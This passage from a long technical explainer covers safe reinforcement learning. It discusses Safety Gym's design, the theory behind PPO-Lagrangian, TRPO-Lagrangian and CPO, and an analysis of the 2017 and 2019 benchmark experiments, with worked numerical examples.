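When the robot reaches the goal, the simulator moves the goal to a new random point at least 0.7 m from the robot. Moving the goal doesn't affect the reward because the simulator measures progress from the new distance. The hazards stay where they were. If the robot runs into the vase on its way to the next goal, it pushes the vase aside without incurring a cost at this level.

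An episode ends after 1,000 steps, regardless of how many goals the robot has reached or hazards it has entered. It ends earlier only if the physics simulation fails or the simulator fails to find room for a new goal in 10,000 attempts.

In PointGoal1, a robot that never moves also completes the episode, with zero return and zero cost. It satisfies any cost limit, so a low cost alone doesn't show that an agent has learned to navigate safely.

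### What the design makes easy and what it leaves out

At each step, the simulator adds all costs into one signal and, by default, replaces any positive total with 1. A robot that touches a vase while inside a hazard has a cost of 1, not 2. With a single signal, each environment needs only one limit, which makes algorithms simple to compare. But all unsafe events then count equally, so a policy can make up for more time in hazards by hitting vases less. Researchers can still set separate limits, because the simulator also reports each kind of cost on its own. The reinforcement learning library ALF lists seven of these separate signals in its code for connecting to Safety Gym, including three for vases.

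Researchers can also turn off the rounding to 1, but unless they adjust the weights, hazards will count for much less than vases. In zifanwu's copy of the cost function, touching a vase then adds at least 1 to the cost, whereas a hazard in PointGoal1 adds nothing at its edge and 0.2 at its centre.

The vase in Goal and the pillar in Push have no cost at Level 1, but the agent can still detect them. As a result, Levels 1 and 2 of each task have the same number of lidar readings, and a network trained at Level 1 can run at Level 2 without changes. Ray and colleagues suggest using the two levels to test whether an agent can adapt to new safety rules. This test is demanding in Goal because an agent that has learned at Level 1 that it can push the vase aside must learn to avoid vases at Level 2.

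Safety Gym leaves the cost limit to the experimenter, so researchers can test the same task under a loose limit, a strict limit or a different kind of constraint. But this also means that no environment has a built-in standard for passing, and two results on PointGoal1 are hard to compare if one study used a limit of 25 and the other a limit of 10.

The random layouts prevent an agent from succeeding by memorising one route. They don't test whether it stays safe in unfamiliar conditions, because the benchmark draws every layout from the same distribution and has no separate test set. Researchers can also turn the randomisation off. OpenAI's *engine.py* generates a new layout for every episode by default. In zifanwu's copy, which follows another research group's changes to speed up training, the default is a fixed layout. The environments keep their original names, so a "PointGoal1" score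 from such a copy is for an easier task than the original.

The most important design choice is that an episode continues after an unsafe event. Episodes normally all have the same length, so researchers can compare returns and costs directly. The agent can also enter hazards many times in a single episode, which gives it plenty of data about danger. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms which learn only from their latest experience, without storing older data or modelling the environment, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Safety Gym lets them do this without lasting damage to the robot.

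As a result, the benchmark leaves out harm that cannot be undone. A robot that enters a hazard can drive out and earn as much reward as before. A robot that fell down a staircase would lose all later reward, so even an agent trained only on reward would have some reason to be careful. It would also have far less data to learn from, since it could fall only once per episode. An algorithm may do well in Safety Gym after thousands of unsafe steps and still be unable to learn under those conditions.

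Vases represent fragile objects, so they come closest to modelling lasting damage. But a vase never breaks, and once it stops moving it adds no further cost unless the robot touches it again. Safety Gym has a setting that adds a cost for every metre a vase has moved from its original place, on every step until the end of the episode. With this setting on, an early collision would add much more cost than a late one. OpenAI set it to zero by default.

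## What theory promises for the standard algorithms

The standard algorithms for tasks with a cost limit are PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. All three build on methods that maximise return and ignore cost.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy network's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the expected return rises fastest. To estimate it, an algorithm needs to know which actions in a batch turned out better than usual. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures this. It is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected return from that state under the policy's usual mix of actions. If turning left leads to an average return of 12 and the usual figure from that state is 10, turning left has an advantage of 2. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the usual figure, and the algorithm compares the prediction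 with what happened. The estimated gradient is then

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

where the hats mark estimates from the batch. A step in this direction tends to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The gradient is reliable only for small steps, because the batch comes from the old policy. After a large change to the policy, the robot visits places that the batch doesn't cover, and the estimated advantages no longer apply. TRPO and PPO differ mainly in how they keep the step small.

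### TRPO's trust region and PPO's clipping

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula. The difference in return between two policies equals the old policy's advantages, added up over the states and actions of the new policy. An algorithm can't use this directly, because the new policy hasn't run yet and nobody knows which states it will visit. TRPO therefore uses the old policy's states and reweights the actions:

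$$\max_\theta\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

The second condition is the trust region. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\delta$ is the largest average divergence that one update may cause. Policies for these robots usually draw each control from a bell curve. If an update moves only the centre of one such curve, a $\delta$ of 0.01 limits the move to about 14% of the curve's standard deviation.

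The theory behind TRPO supports a more cautious algorithm than TRPO itself. Schulman and colleagues prove that return never falls if each update maximises the reweighted advantages minus a penalty on the largest divergence in any state. The penalty's coefficient is $4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. At a discount of 0.99 the coefficient is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, which would make the updates very small. TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed trust region, and the largest divergence with the average one. The second change is a heuristic, so the proof doesn't carry over to TRPO.

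PPO drops the trust region and changes the objective instead. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write $\rho_t$ for the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities and maximise

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. Take an action with an advantage of 2. Once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, its term reaches 2.4 and stays there, so the algorithm gains nothing by making it more likely still. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio has risen to 1.5 by mistake, the minimum is −3 rather than −2.4, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

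"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither. Clipping is simple and works well, but it doesn't bound the size of an update, because it only removes the incentive to move the policy further. The PPO that Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym therefore also stops updating on a batch early if the policy has moved too far.

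### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method brings the cost limit into the objective. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's average return and $J_c(\pi)$ for its average cost. The method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of a unit of cost. This is the original problem in another form. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the whole expression as low as one likes. If the policy keeps to the limit, the lowest value comes from setting $\lambda$ to zero (or from any $\lambda$, if the cost is exactly $d$), and what remains is the return. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the highest return among those the limit allows.

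A learning algorithm can't search all prices for every policy, so it alternates between two small steps. The policy step treats $\lambda$ as fixed and follows the gradient of $J_r-\lambda J_c$. In practice, this means replacing the advantage with a combined one:

$$A_\lambda(s,a)=A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)$$

The cost advantage $A_c$ is the amount by which an action raises expected future cost above the usual level. PPO-Lagrangian puts the combined advantage into PPO's clipped objective, and TRPO-Lagrangian puts it into TRPO's problem with the trust region. The multiplier step then moves the price in proportion to the excess:

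$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

Suppose a batch has an average episode cost of 40, the limit is 25, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.035. The excess is 15, so the multiplier rises by 0.525, say from 0.2 to 0.725. With the old multiplier, an action with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1.2, such as cutting across the corner of a hazard, had a combined advantage of 0.26, so the algorithm made it more likely. The new multiplier lowers the combined advantage to −0.37, so the algorithm now makes the action less likely.

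Implementations differ in how they handle the multiplier $\lambda$, and this affects training. SafePO, the library released with Safety-Gymnasium, updates $\lambda$ by passing the excess cost to Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is about 0.035 whether the cost is 40 or 400, so $\lambda$ doesn't rise proportionally faster after a severe violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the combined gradient by $1+\lambda$, because a large $\lambda$ would otherwise cause very large changes to the network. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined signal would have to relearn its predictions whenever $\lambda$ changed.

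The effect of a given step size depends on the scale of the rewards. With a step size of 0.001, the robot with three policies drove Straight for eight batches before Detour became the better choice. If every reward doubles, it drives Straight for 15 batches, although the task and the limit are the same.

### What duality proves

Alternating between updates to the policy and to the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ makes sense only if the order of the two searches doesn't matter. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ using the best policy for each value of $\lambda$ is solving the dual problem, where the minimum over $\lambda$ is on the outside. The dual can have a higher optimal value than the original problem, and the difference is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies, and close to zero for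 networks flexible enough to approximate them.

The robot example shows both the result and its limits. With a limit of 25, the three policies score as follows at price $\lambda$:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 | 60 | $30-35\lambda$ |
| Detour | 20 | 20 | $20+5\lambda$ |
| Clear floor only | 8 | 0 | $8+25\lambda$ |

The highest of the three scores varies with $\lambda$ and reaches its minimum, 21.25, at $\lambda=0.25$. The best permitted mixture, which drives Straight in one episode out of eight, has the same return, so there is no gap if the robot may mix policies. If it had to choose one of the three, the best permitted return would be 20, and the gap would be 1.25.

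*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this theorem to argue that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for the right multiplier. But the right multiplier doesn't always give the right policy, because Straight and Detour tie at a multiplier of 0.25, as they did under a fixed penalty. Suppose the policy step always finds the best single policy for the current multiplier. At a step size of 0.001, each batch of driving Straight raises the multiplier by 0.035 and each batch of taking the Detour lowers it by 0.005, so in the long run the robot drives Straight in one batch out of eight. The average over training matches the optimal mixture, but depending on when training stops, the final policy is either Straight, which is far over the limit, or Detour, which gives up some return.

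The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy must satisfy the limit under a range of possible transition probabilities, as a robot might need to if its simulator were inaccurate. In this example, the duality gap is zero when the range is a single value and positive otherwise.

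### Why the multiplier lags

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

The update rule causes a further delay. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the limit, except that it can't go below zero. It keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even if cost is falling fast, and peaks only when cost gets back to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so cost keeps falling below the limit.

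For example, suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, and a multiplier of 0.50 holds the cost steady. Each 0.01 above 0.50 lowers the next batch's cost by 1, and each 0.01 below raises it by 1. The multiplier starts at 0.50 and the cost at 40.

| Batch | Average cost | Multiplier after the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.35 |
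| 6 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.65 |

Batch 7 repeats batch 1, so the cycle continues indefinitely. In batch 2 the cost is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is at its highest, so the policy becomes more cautious than necessary. In batch 5 the cost is again at the limit, but the multiplier is at its lowest, and the next two batches each exceed the limit by 15. The average cost over the six batches is 25, so judging by the cost rate, the learner would appear to have kept perfectly to its limit.

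In control engineering, a controller that acts on the accumulated error is an integral controller, and a lag of a quarter of a cycle between cost and multiplier is typical of a badly tuned one. Stooke and colleagues derive the oscillation from the equations of the method, following an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988. In their notation, the method minimises a loss $f$ subject to $g=0$. If both steps are tiny, so that the parameters $x$ change smoothly, combining the two update rules gives

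$$\ddot{x}+M\dot{x}+\alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad M=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters towards the limit, and $M$, which depends on the curvature of the loss and the constraint, acts as friction. If $M$ is positive definite, so that it resists motion in every direction, the oscillations die out and the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint. The example in the table has no friction, so it keeps cycling. When training a neural network, there is no guarantee of enough friction to stop the oscillations.

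In practice, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. A larger step size for the multiplier made the swings shorter and smaller, but too large a step reduced the return, because noise made the multiplier jump between extremes and the agent had few steady periods in which to learn the task. Their remedy is PID control, which also responds to the current excess and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty for methods with a single multiplier.

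### How CPO chooses an update

CPO avoids the lag by not storing a multiplier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, compute a new one at every update, from the current cost and the current gradients. Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy the limit and lie close to the current policy $\pi_k$. That would require knowing the cost of policies that haven't run. CPO uses the same substitution as TRPO and estimates the new cost from the old policy's states:

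$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d$$

Even this is too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. Within a small trust region, however, the objective and the cost are nearly linear in the parameters, and the KL divergence is nearly quadratic. With $x$ for the change in parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\quad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

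Here $g$ is the gradient of the return, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, $c=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess over the limit, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the parameters move. The solution has the form

$$x=\frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of cost and $\kappa$ sets the length of the step. With one constraint, both have an explicit formula.

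TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both move in a direction of the form $H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$. TRPO-Lagrangian carries $\lambda$ over from past batches, while CPO solves for the value that just satisfies the linearised limit.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region is large enough to bring the cost back to the limit. CPO then ignores the return and takes the recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as the trust region permits:

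$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

An example with two policy parameters and a circular trust region of radius 1 is enough to show all the cases. Raising the first parameter by 1 adds 3 to the return and 10 to the cost. Raising the second by 1 adds 4 to the return and nothing to the cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted cost | Change in return | Multiplier |
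|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 | +5 | 0 |
| 25 | (0, 1) | 25 | +4 | 0.3 |
| 31 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 25 | +1.4 | 0.6 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | 30 | −3 | none (recovery step) |

At a cost of 10, the limit has no effect, and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At a cost of 31, CPO gives up some of the possible return to get back to the limit in one update. TRPO-Lagrangian with a stored multiplier of 0.1 would instead raise the cost from 31 to about 35, and would keep raising it until the multiplier had grown large enough.

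Finally, because the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, CPO checks the proposed step against the batch. If the step breaks the estimated cost limit or the trust region, a line search shortens it until it passes.

### The bound on constraint violation

The 2017 paper contains a theoretical update with a full guarantee. It charges each candidate policy an extra amount of cost that grows with its divergence from the old policy, enough to cover the worst possible estimation error from using the old policy's states. If the first policy satisfies the limit, so do all later ones, and the return never falls. The steps would be too small to be useful, for the same reason as in TRPO's theory. CPO leaves out the extra charge and relies on the trust region, which gives a weaker result:

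$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Both $J_c$ and $d$ are discounted here. $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change, up or down, in expected future cost from any state when the new policy chooses one action there and the old policy chooses all later ones.

With a discount of 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon_c\approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$$

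When cost is 0 or 1 per step, the maximum discounted cost is $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$, reached by a policy that is unsafe at every step. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, spread evenly, corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5. The bound therefore rules out no policy unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.07.

Such a small $\epsilon_c$ is unlikely. If a robot at the edge of a hazard would enter it on the next step half the time under the old policy and always under the new one, the immediate cost alone makes the change 0.5. The bound then permits a discounted cost of about 700, seven times the maximum possible. The trust region doesn't prevent this because it limits only the average divergence over states, so the policy may still change a great deal in one state.

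The number is so large because the proof assumes the worst case twice, and each time adds a factor of about 100. A KL divergence of 0.01 means that, on average over the old policy's states, the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most about 7%. Over the roughly 100 steps that matter at a discount of 0.99, a 7% difference per step can lead the new policy to quite different states, which gives the first factor. The second comes from adding up the cost advantages over the same 100 steps as if every unfamiliar state were the worst one.

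Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound only slowly, because $\delta$ is under a square root. To guarantee a violation of no more than 1 when $\epsilon_c$ is 0.5, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00000002, half a million times smaller than 0.01. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis to a stricter constraint, but its bound also loosens as the discount approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks.

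The result still has some value because it proves that the possible violation goes to zero as the trust region shrinks, which justifies limiting the step in this way. It also shows that violations need not build up across updates, because each update starts from the current policy's cost and applies the same limit again. Lagrangian methods have no comparable bound for their intermediate policies. But the phrase "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in the paper's abstract suggests much more than the theorem guarantees at ordinary settings. If CPO stays close to a limit in practice, that is because typical errors are far smaller than the worst case, which only experiments can show.

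### What the bound leaves out

The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly and knows the true costs and advantages. Real CPO does neither.

The first problem is sampling error. In the Safety Gym experiments, a batch for the simpler robots contained 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes and zero in the rest, so that its true average is 25. The average of 30 episodes will typically be off by about 8. If a batch's average is below the true average, CPO's update allows the policy to take more risk. CPO leaves no margin for this error because it targets the limit itself.

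The critic also introduces errors. The 2017 experiments estimated advantages using a method with an adjustable setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the method relies mostly on observed costs rather than the critic's predictions. Achiam and colleagues found that for the more complex robots, a setting of 1 greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. With an overestimated gradient, CPO's predicted cost reduction for each small change is too large. They chose 0.5 after a search, so even CPO, which has a theoretical guarantee, needed tuning to stay safe.

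Linearisation is a third source of error. The line search only partly corrects it, because it tests the shortened step on the same batch, using the same advantage estimates and the old policy's states. A policy that passes may still exceed the limit when it runs. The recovery step has no guarantee beyond the size of the trust region, and an untrained agent that starts above the limit may need many recovery steps.

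The theorem also doesn't match the benchmark, because it applies to discounted costs, while Safety Gym limits the undiscounted sum of costs over 1,000 steps. With a discount of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a cost at the start. A policy could therefore satisfy the discounted limit and still be unsafe for the whole second half of the episode.

Achiam and colleagues expected approximations to cause constraint violations, so they added a safety margin using a method they call cost shaping. A separate network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs some cost before it reaches an unsafe state.

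### CPO's first experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay within a strip much narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. They trained a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. A limit of 0.1 allows one bomb every ten episodes, and 0.2 allows one every five.

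The main baseline for CPO was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method with a stored multiplier. PDO used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so it was essentially TRPO-Lagrangian. The comparison used five runs of each algorithm on the point tasks and ten on the others. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every environment and kept it there. PDO usually satisfied the limit by the end, but often over- or under-corrected on the way. In the ant's Circle task, PDO's cost was close to the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise.

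Starting the multiplier high didn't solve the problem. With an initial value of 1,000, PDO satisfied the limit on the point tasks but could lose a substantial part of its return. The experiments also supported the argument against fixed penalties. In the ant's Circle task, agents ignored the limit when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

These results are good evidence that a newly computed multiplier can respond faster than a stored one. The theorem doesn't explain why costs stayed so close to the limit, because at the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, its bound allows a violation of about 5,600 times $\epsilon_c$.

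The comparison was also narrow. Except in the point robot's Gather task, the learning curves show the shaped cost, which includes the predictor's margin. In a separate test, CPO without cost shaping still came close to satisfying the true limit, though shaping generally helped. PDO depends heavily on its multiplier's step size. Achiam and colleagues tried two values, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. The Circle task has the same boundaries in every episode, and the point robot's Gather episodes last only 15 steps.

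Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's first author, found that Lagrangian methods kept costs near the limit in Safety Gym, while CPO overshot it. This surprised them, and it is the opposite of what one would expect from the evidence above. Their version of CPO had no failure predictor, and their tasks had episodes of 1,000 steps, each with a new arrangement of hazards.

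## The 2019 baseline experiment

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym with baseline results for later researchers to compare against. They trained five algorithms. PPO and TRPO learned from the reward alone, to check that the tasks tested safety. If agents trained without a cost signal were safe anyway, the benchmark would not measure safety. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO also used the cost and had to keep it within a limit.

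### The set-up

Each algorithm trained three times in each of the 18 environments at Levels 1 and 2, with a different random seed for each of the three runs. The seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions. The experiment totaled 270 runs and 10.8 billion steps.

The cost limit was 25 in every environment, and every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 policy updates. Doggo trained for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000, or about 1,667 updates. The policy and the critic were separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

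Ray and colleagues adjusted the algorithms' settings by hand until the results were reasonable. They warn that the scores don't show the best that each type of algorithm can do.

### Three measurements and a common scale

The experiment recorded three quantities throughout training:

- the average episode return, $J_r$
- the average episode cost, $J_c$, which should end at or below 25
- the cost rate, $\rho_c$, which is all cost so far divided by all steps so far

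Returns and costs vary a good deal between environments, so a plain average would give most weight to those with the largest numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divided each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved in the same environment:

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

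$\bar M_c$ is the normalised violation, the excess over the limit as a share of PPO's excess. The $10^{-6}$ only prevents division by zero. PPO's return and cost are averages over its last five rounds of training, to reduce noise, and its cost rate is the value at the end of training.

Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20, a cost of 75 and a cost rate of 0.08, and another algorithm ends the same task with a return of 12, a cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.04. The second algorithm's normalised return is 0.6 and its normalised cost rate is 0.5. It exceeds the cost limit of 25 by 10 and PPO exceeds it by 50, so its normalised violation is 0.2.

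The violation score never goes below zero, so a run under the cost limit can't offset one over it. Even an algorithm that meets the limit on average will therefore usually score a little above zero. If three runs end with costs of 20, 25 and 30, their average is exactly at the limit, but the last run is 5 over. Their average violation is 0.033 on the scale above.

A drawback of the scale is that the same excess counts for less in an environment where PPO is very unsafe. An excess of 10 scores 0.2 if PPO's cost is 75, but only 0.05 if it is 225.

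Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so a robot that never moves ranks above one with a return of 20 and a cost of 26. Between two agents that keep the limit after the same amount of training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The rule is looser for averages over many environments, where the violation must be zero or "within noise of zero". Ray and colleagues don't specify how much noise that allows.

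### Results over all 18 environments

The table gives the averages at the end of training. PPO scores 1 in every column by definition.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Both Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost, but their return was only a quarter to a third of PPO's. The small excess that remains could come from runs scattered closely around the limit, as in the example with costs of 20, 25 and 30. CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return but removed well under half of the excess cost.

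Under the ranking rule, the Lagrangian methods beat CPO despite their much lower returns. Neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. The tables give no error bars and there were three runs per environment, so the small gap between their cost rates may be due to chance.

Ray and colleagues conclude that there is a meaningful trade-off between reward and cost. The unconstrained algorithms partly support this, because they earned high returns by taking unsafe actions. It is harder to tell how much return an agent must give up to be safe, because no one knew the highest return possible within the cost limit. A score of 0.24 may therefore reflect a difficult task or a weak algorithm. In PointGoal1, hazards cover about a ninth of the floor and the detours are short, so a large loss of return is more likely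 due to a weak algorithm. Ray and colleagues call for stronger or better-tuned algorithms, and would count a result as progress only if return and cost rate both improved while the final policy kept to the limit.

### Differences between levels and robots

The overall averages combine very different results, so the next table splits them by level and robot. Each cell lists the normalised return first and the violation second.

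| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 / 0.034 | 0.509 / 0.024 | 0.946 / 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 / 0.019 | 0.153 / 0.013 | 0.621 / 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.005 / 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.794 / 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

The Lagrangian methods' normalised return fell by about two thirds from Level 1 to Level 2. They still kept close to the limit, but made little progress on the tasks with so many more unsafe elements present. In its announcement, OpenAI described the simplest environments as easy to solve and the hardest as possibly too hard for the techniques of the time.

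CPO's lower violation score at Level 2 doesn't show that it came closer to the limit there, because the score divides CPO's excess cost by PPO's, and PPO's cost rises from Level 1 to Level 2. In PointGoal, for example, the cost axis on the learning curves extends to 80 at Level 1 and 250 at Level 2. The increase varies by task, and for the Button tasks the axes end at the same value at both levels.

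In the Point environments, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.348, but much of this gap exists because TRPO outperforms PPO even without constraints. Unconstrained TRPO earned 1.436 times as much as PPO with this robot, so TRPO-Lagrangian kept roughly 39% of the return of the algorithm it builds on, and PPO-Lagrangian kept 35%. CPO's return of 1.005 matches PPO's, but CPO also builds on TRPO, and it kept only about 70% of TRPO's return.

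The results for Doggo were the worst. PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was barely higher. Without a cost limit, PPO and TRPO learned to walk and earned high returns. The Lagrangian methods earned nontrivial returns under a limit in several environments with the simple Point robot, but they failed when the robot had to learn to walk and stay safe at the same time.

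PPO-Lagrangian's violation score for Doggo is slightly above zero, so at least one run ended over the limit and the robots were not all standing still, even though the average return was zero. Plausibly, an untrained Doggo stumbles into hazards before it can steer, the multiplier rises, and the easiest way to reduce the cost is to move less, which gives the policy little chance to learn a gait. Ray and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and say only that safe locomotion needs more research.

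CPO learned to move Doggo, the four-legged robot, with a return of 0.552, but its violation of 1.065 was as bad as that of an unconstrained algorithm. None of the three constrained algorithms made Doggo both useful and safe.

Doggo also has a large effect on the overall averages. It accounts for a third of the environments but 60% of CPO's total violation. CPO's violation averages 0.593 over all 18 environments and 0.357 over those with Point and Car, the two simpler robots, where it still clearly breaks the limit.

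The smaller test set SG6 has only one Doggo task and one Level 2 task. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 on SG6, compared with 0.331 on the full set, and PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.38, compared with 0.24. An algorithm tested only on SG6 can therefore look far better than an equally good one tested on all 18 tasks. The subset also changes the ranking of the two Lagrangian methods. TRPO-Lagrangian ranks above PPO-Lagrangian on SG6 because its cost rate is 0.001 lower, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

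### Did it overturn the 2017 result?

Experiments by Achiam and colleagues in 2017 had favoured CPO over a Lagrangian method. OpenAI's announcement called the new results preliminary but said they overturned a previous result in the field. The 2017 and 2019 experiments differed in several ways.

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 5 | 18 |
| Runs of each | 5 or 10 | 3 |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
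| Episodes per batch | About 50 to 3,300 | 30, or 60 for Doggo |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Failure predictor | In 4 of the 5 | None |

The 2017 paper claimed that CPO keeps the cost close to the limit, and that Lagrangian methods over- and under-correct during training but usually satisfy the limit in the end. The 2019 results contradict only the claim about CPO. The low final violation for the Lagrangian methods matches the 2017 claim about them.

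Three runs per environment are too few to rank algorithms with similar results in any single environment. But differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain CPO's failure. Over 54 runs per algorithm, CPO's average violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method, and it was much higher with each of the three robots.

Hand tuning is a more serious concern. Achiam warns in his thesis that differences in reported performance between deep-learning methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. CPO is sensitive to its settings. In 2017, a poor choice of setting for estimating cost advantages made it take unsafe steps with the more complex robots. A similar mistake in Safety Gym would produce the same kind of result as a flaw in the algorithm. In the experiment's favour, one of the people running it was CPO's first author, who had good reason to want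 CPO to do well.

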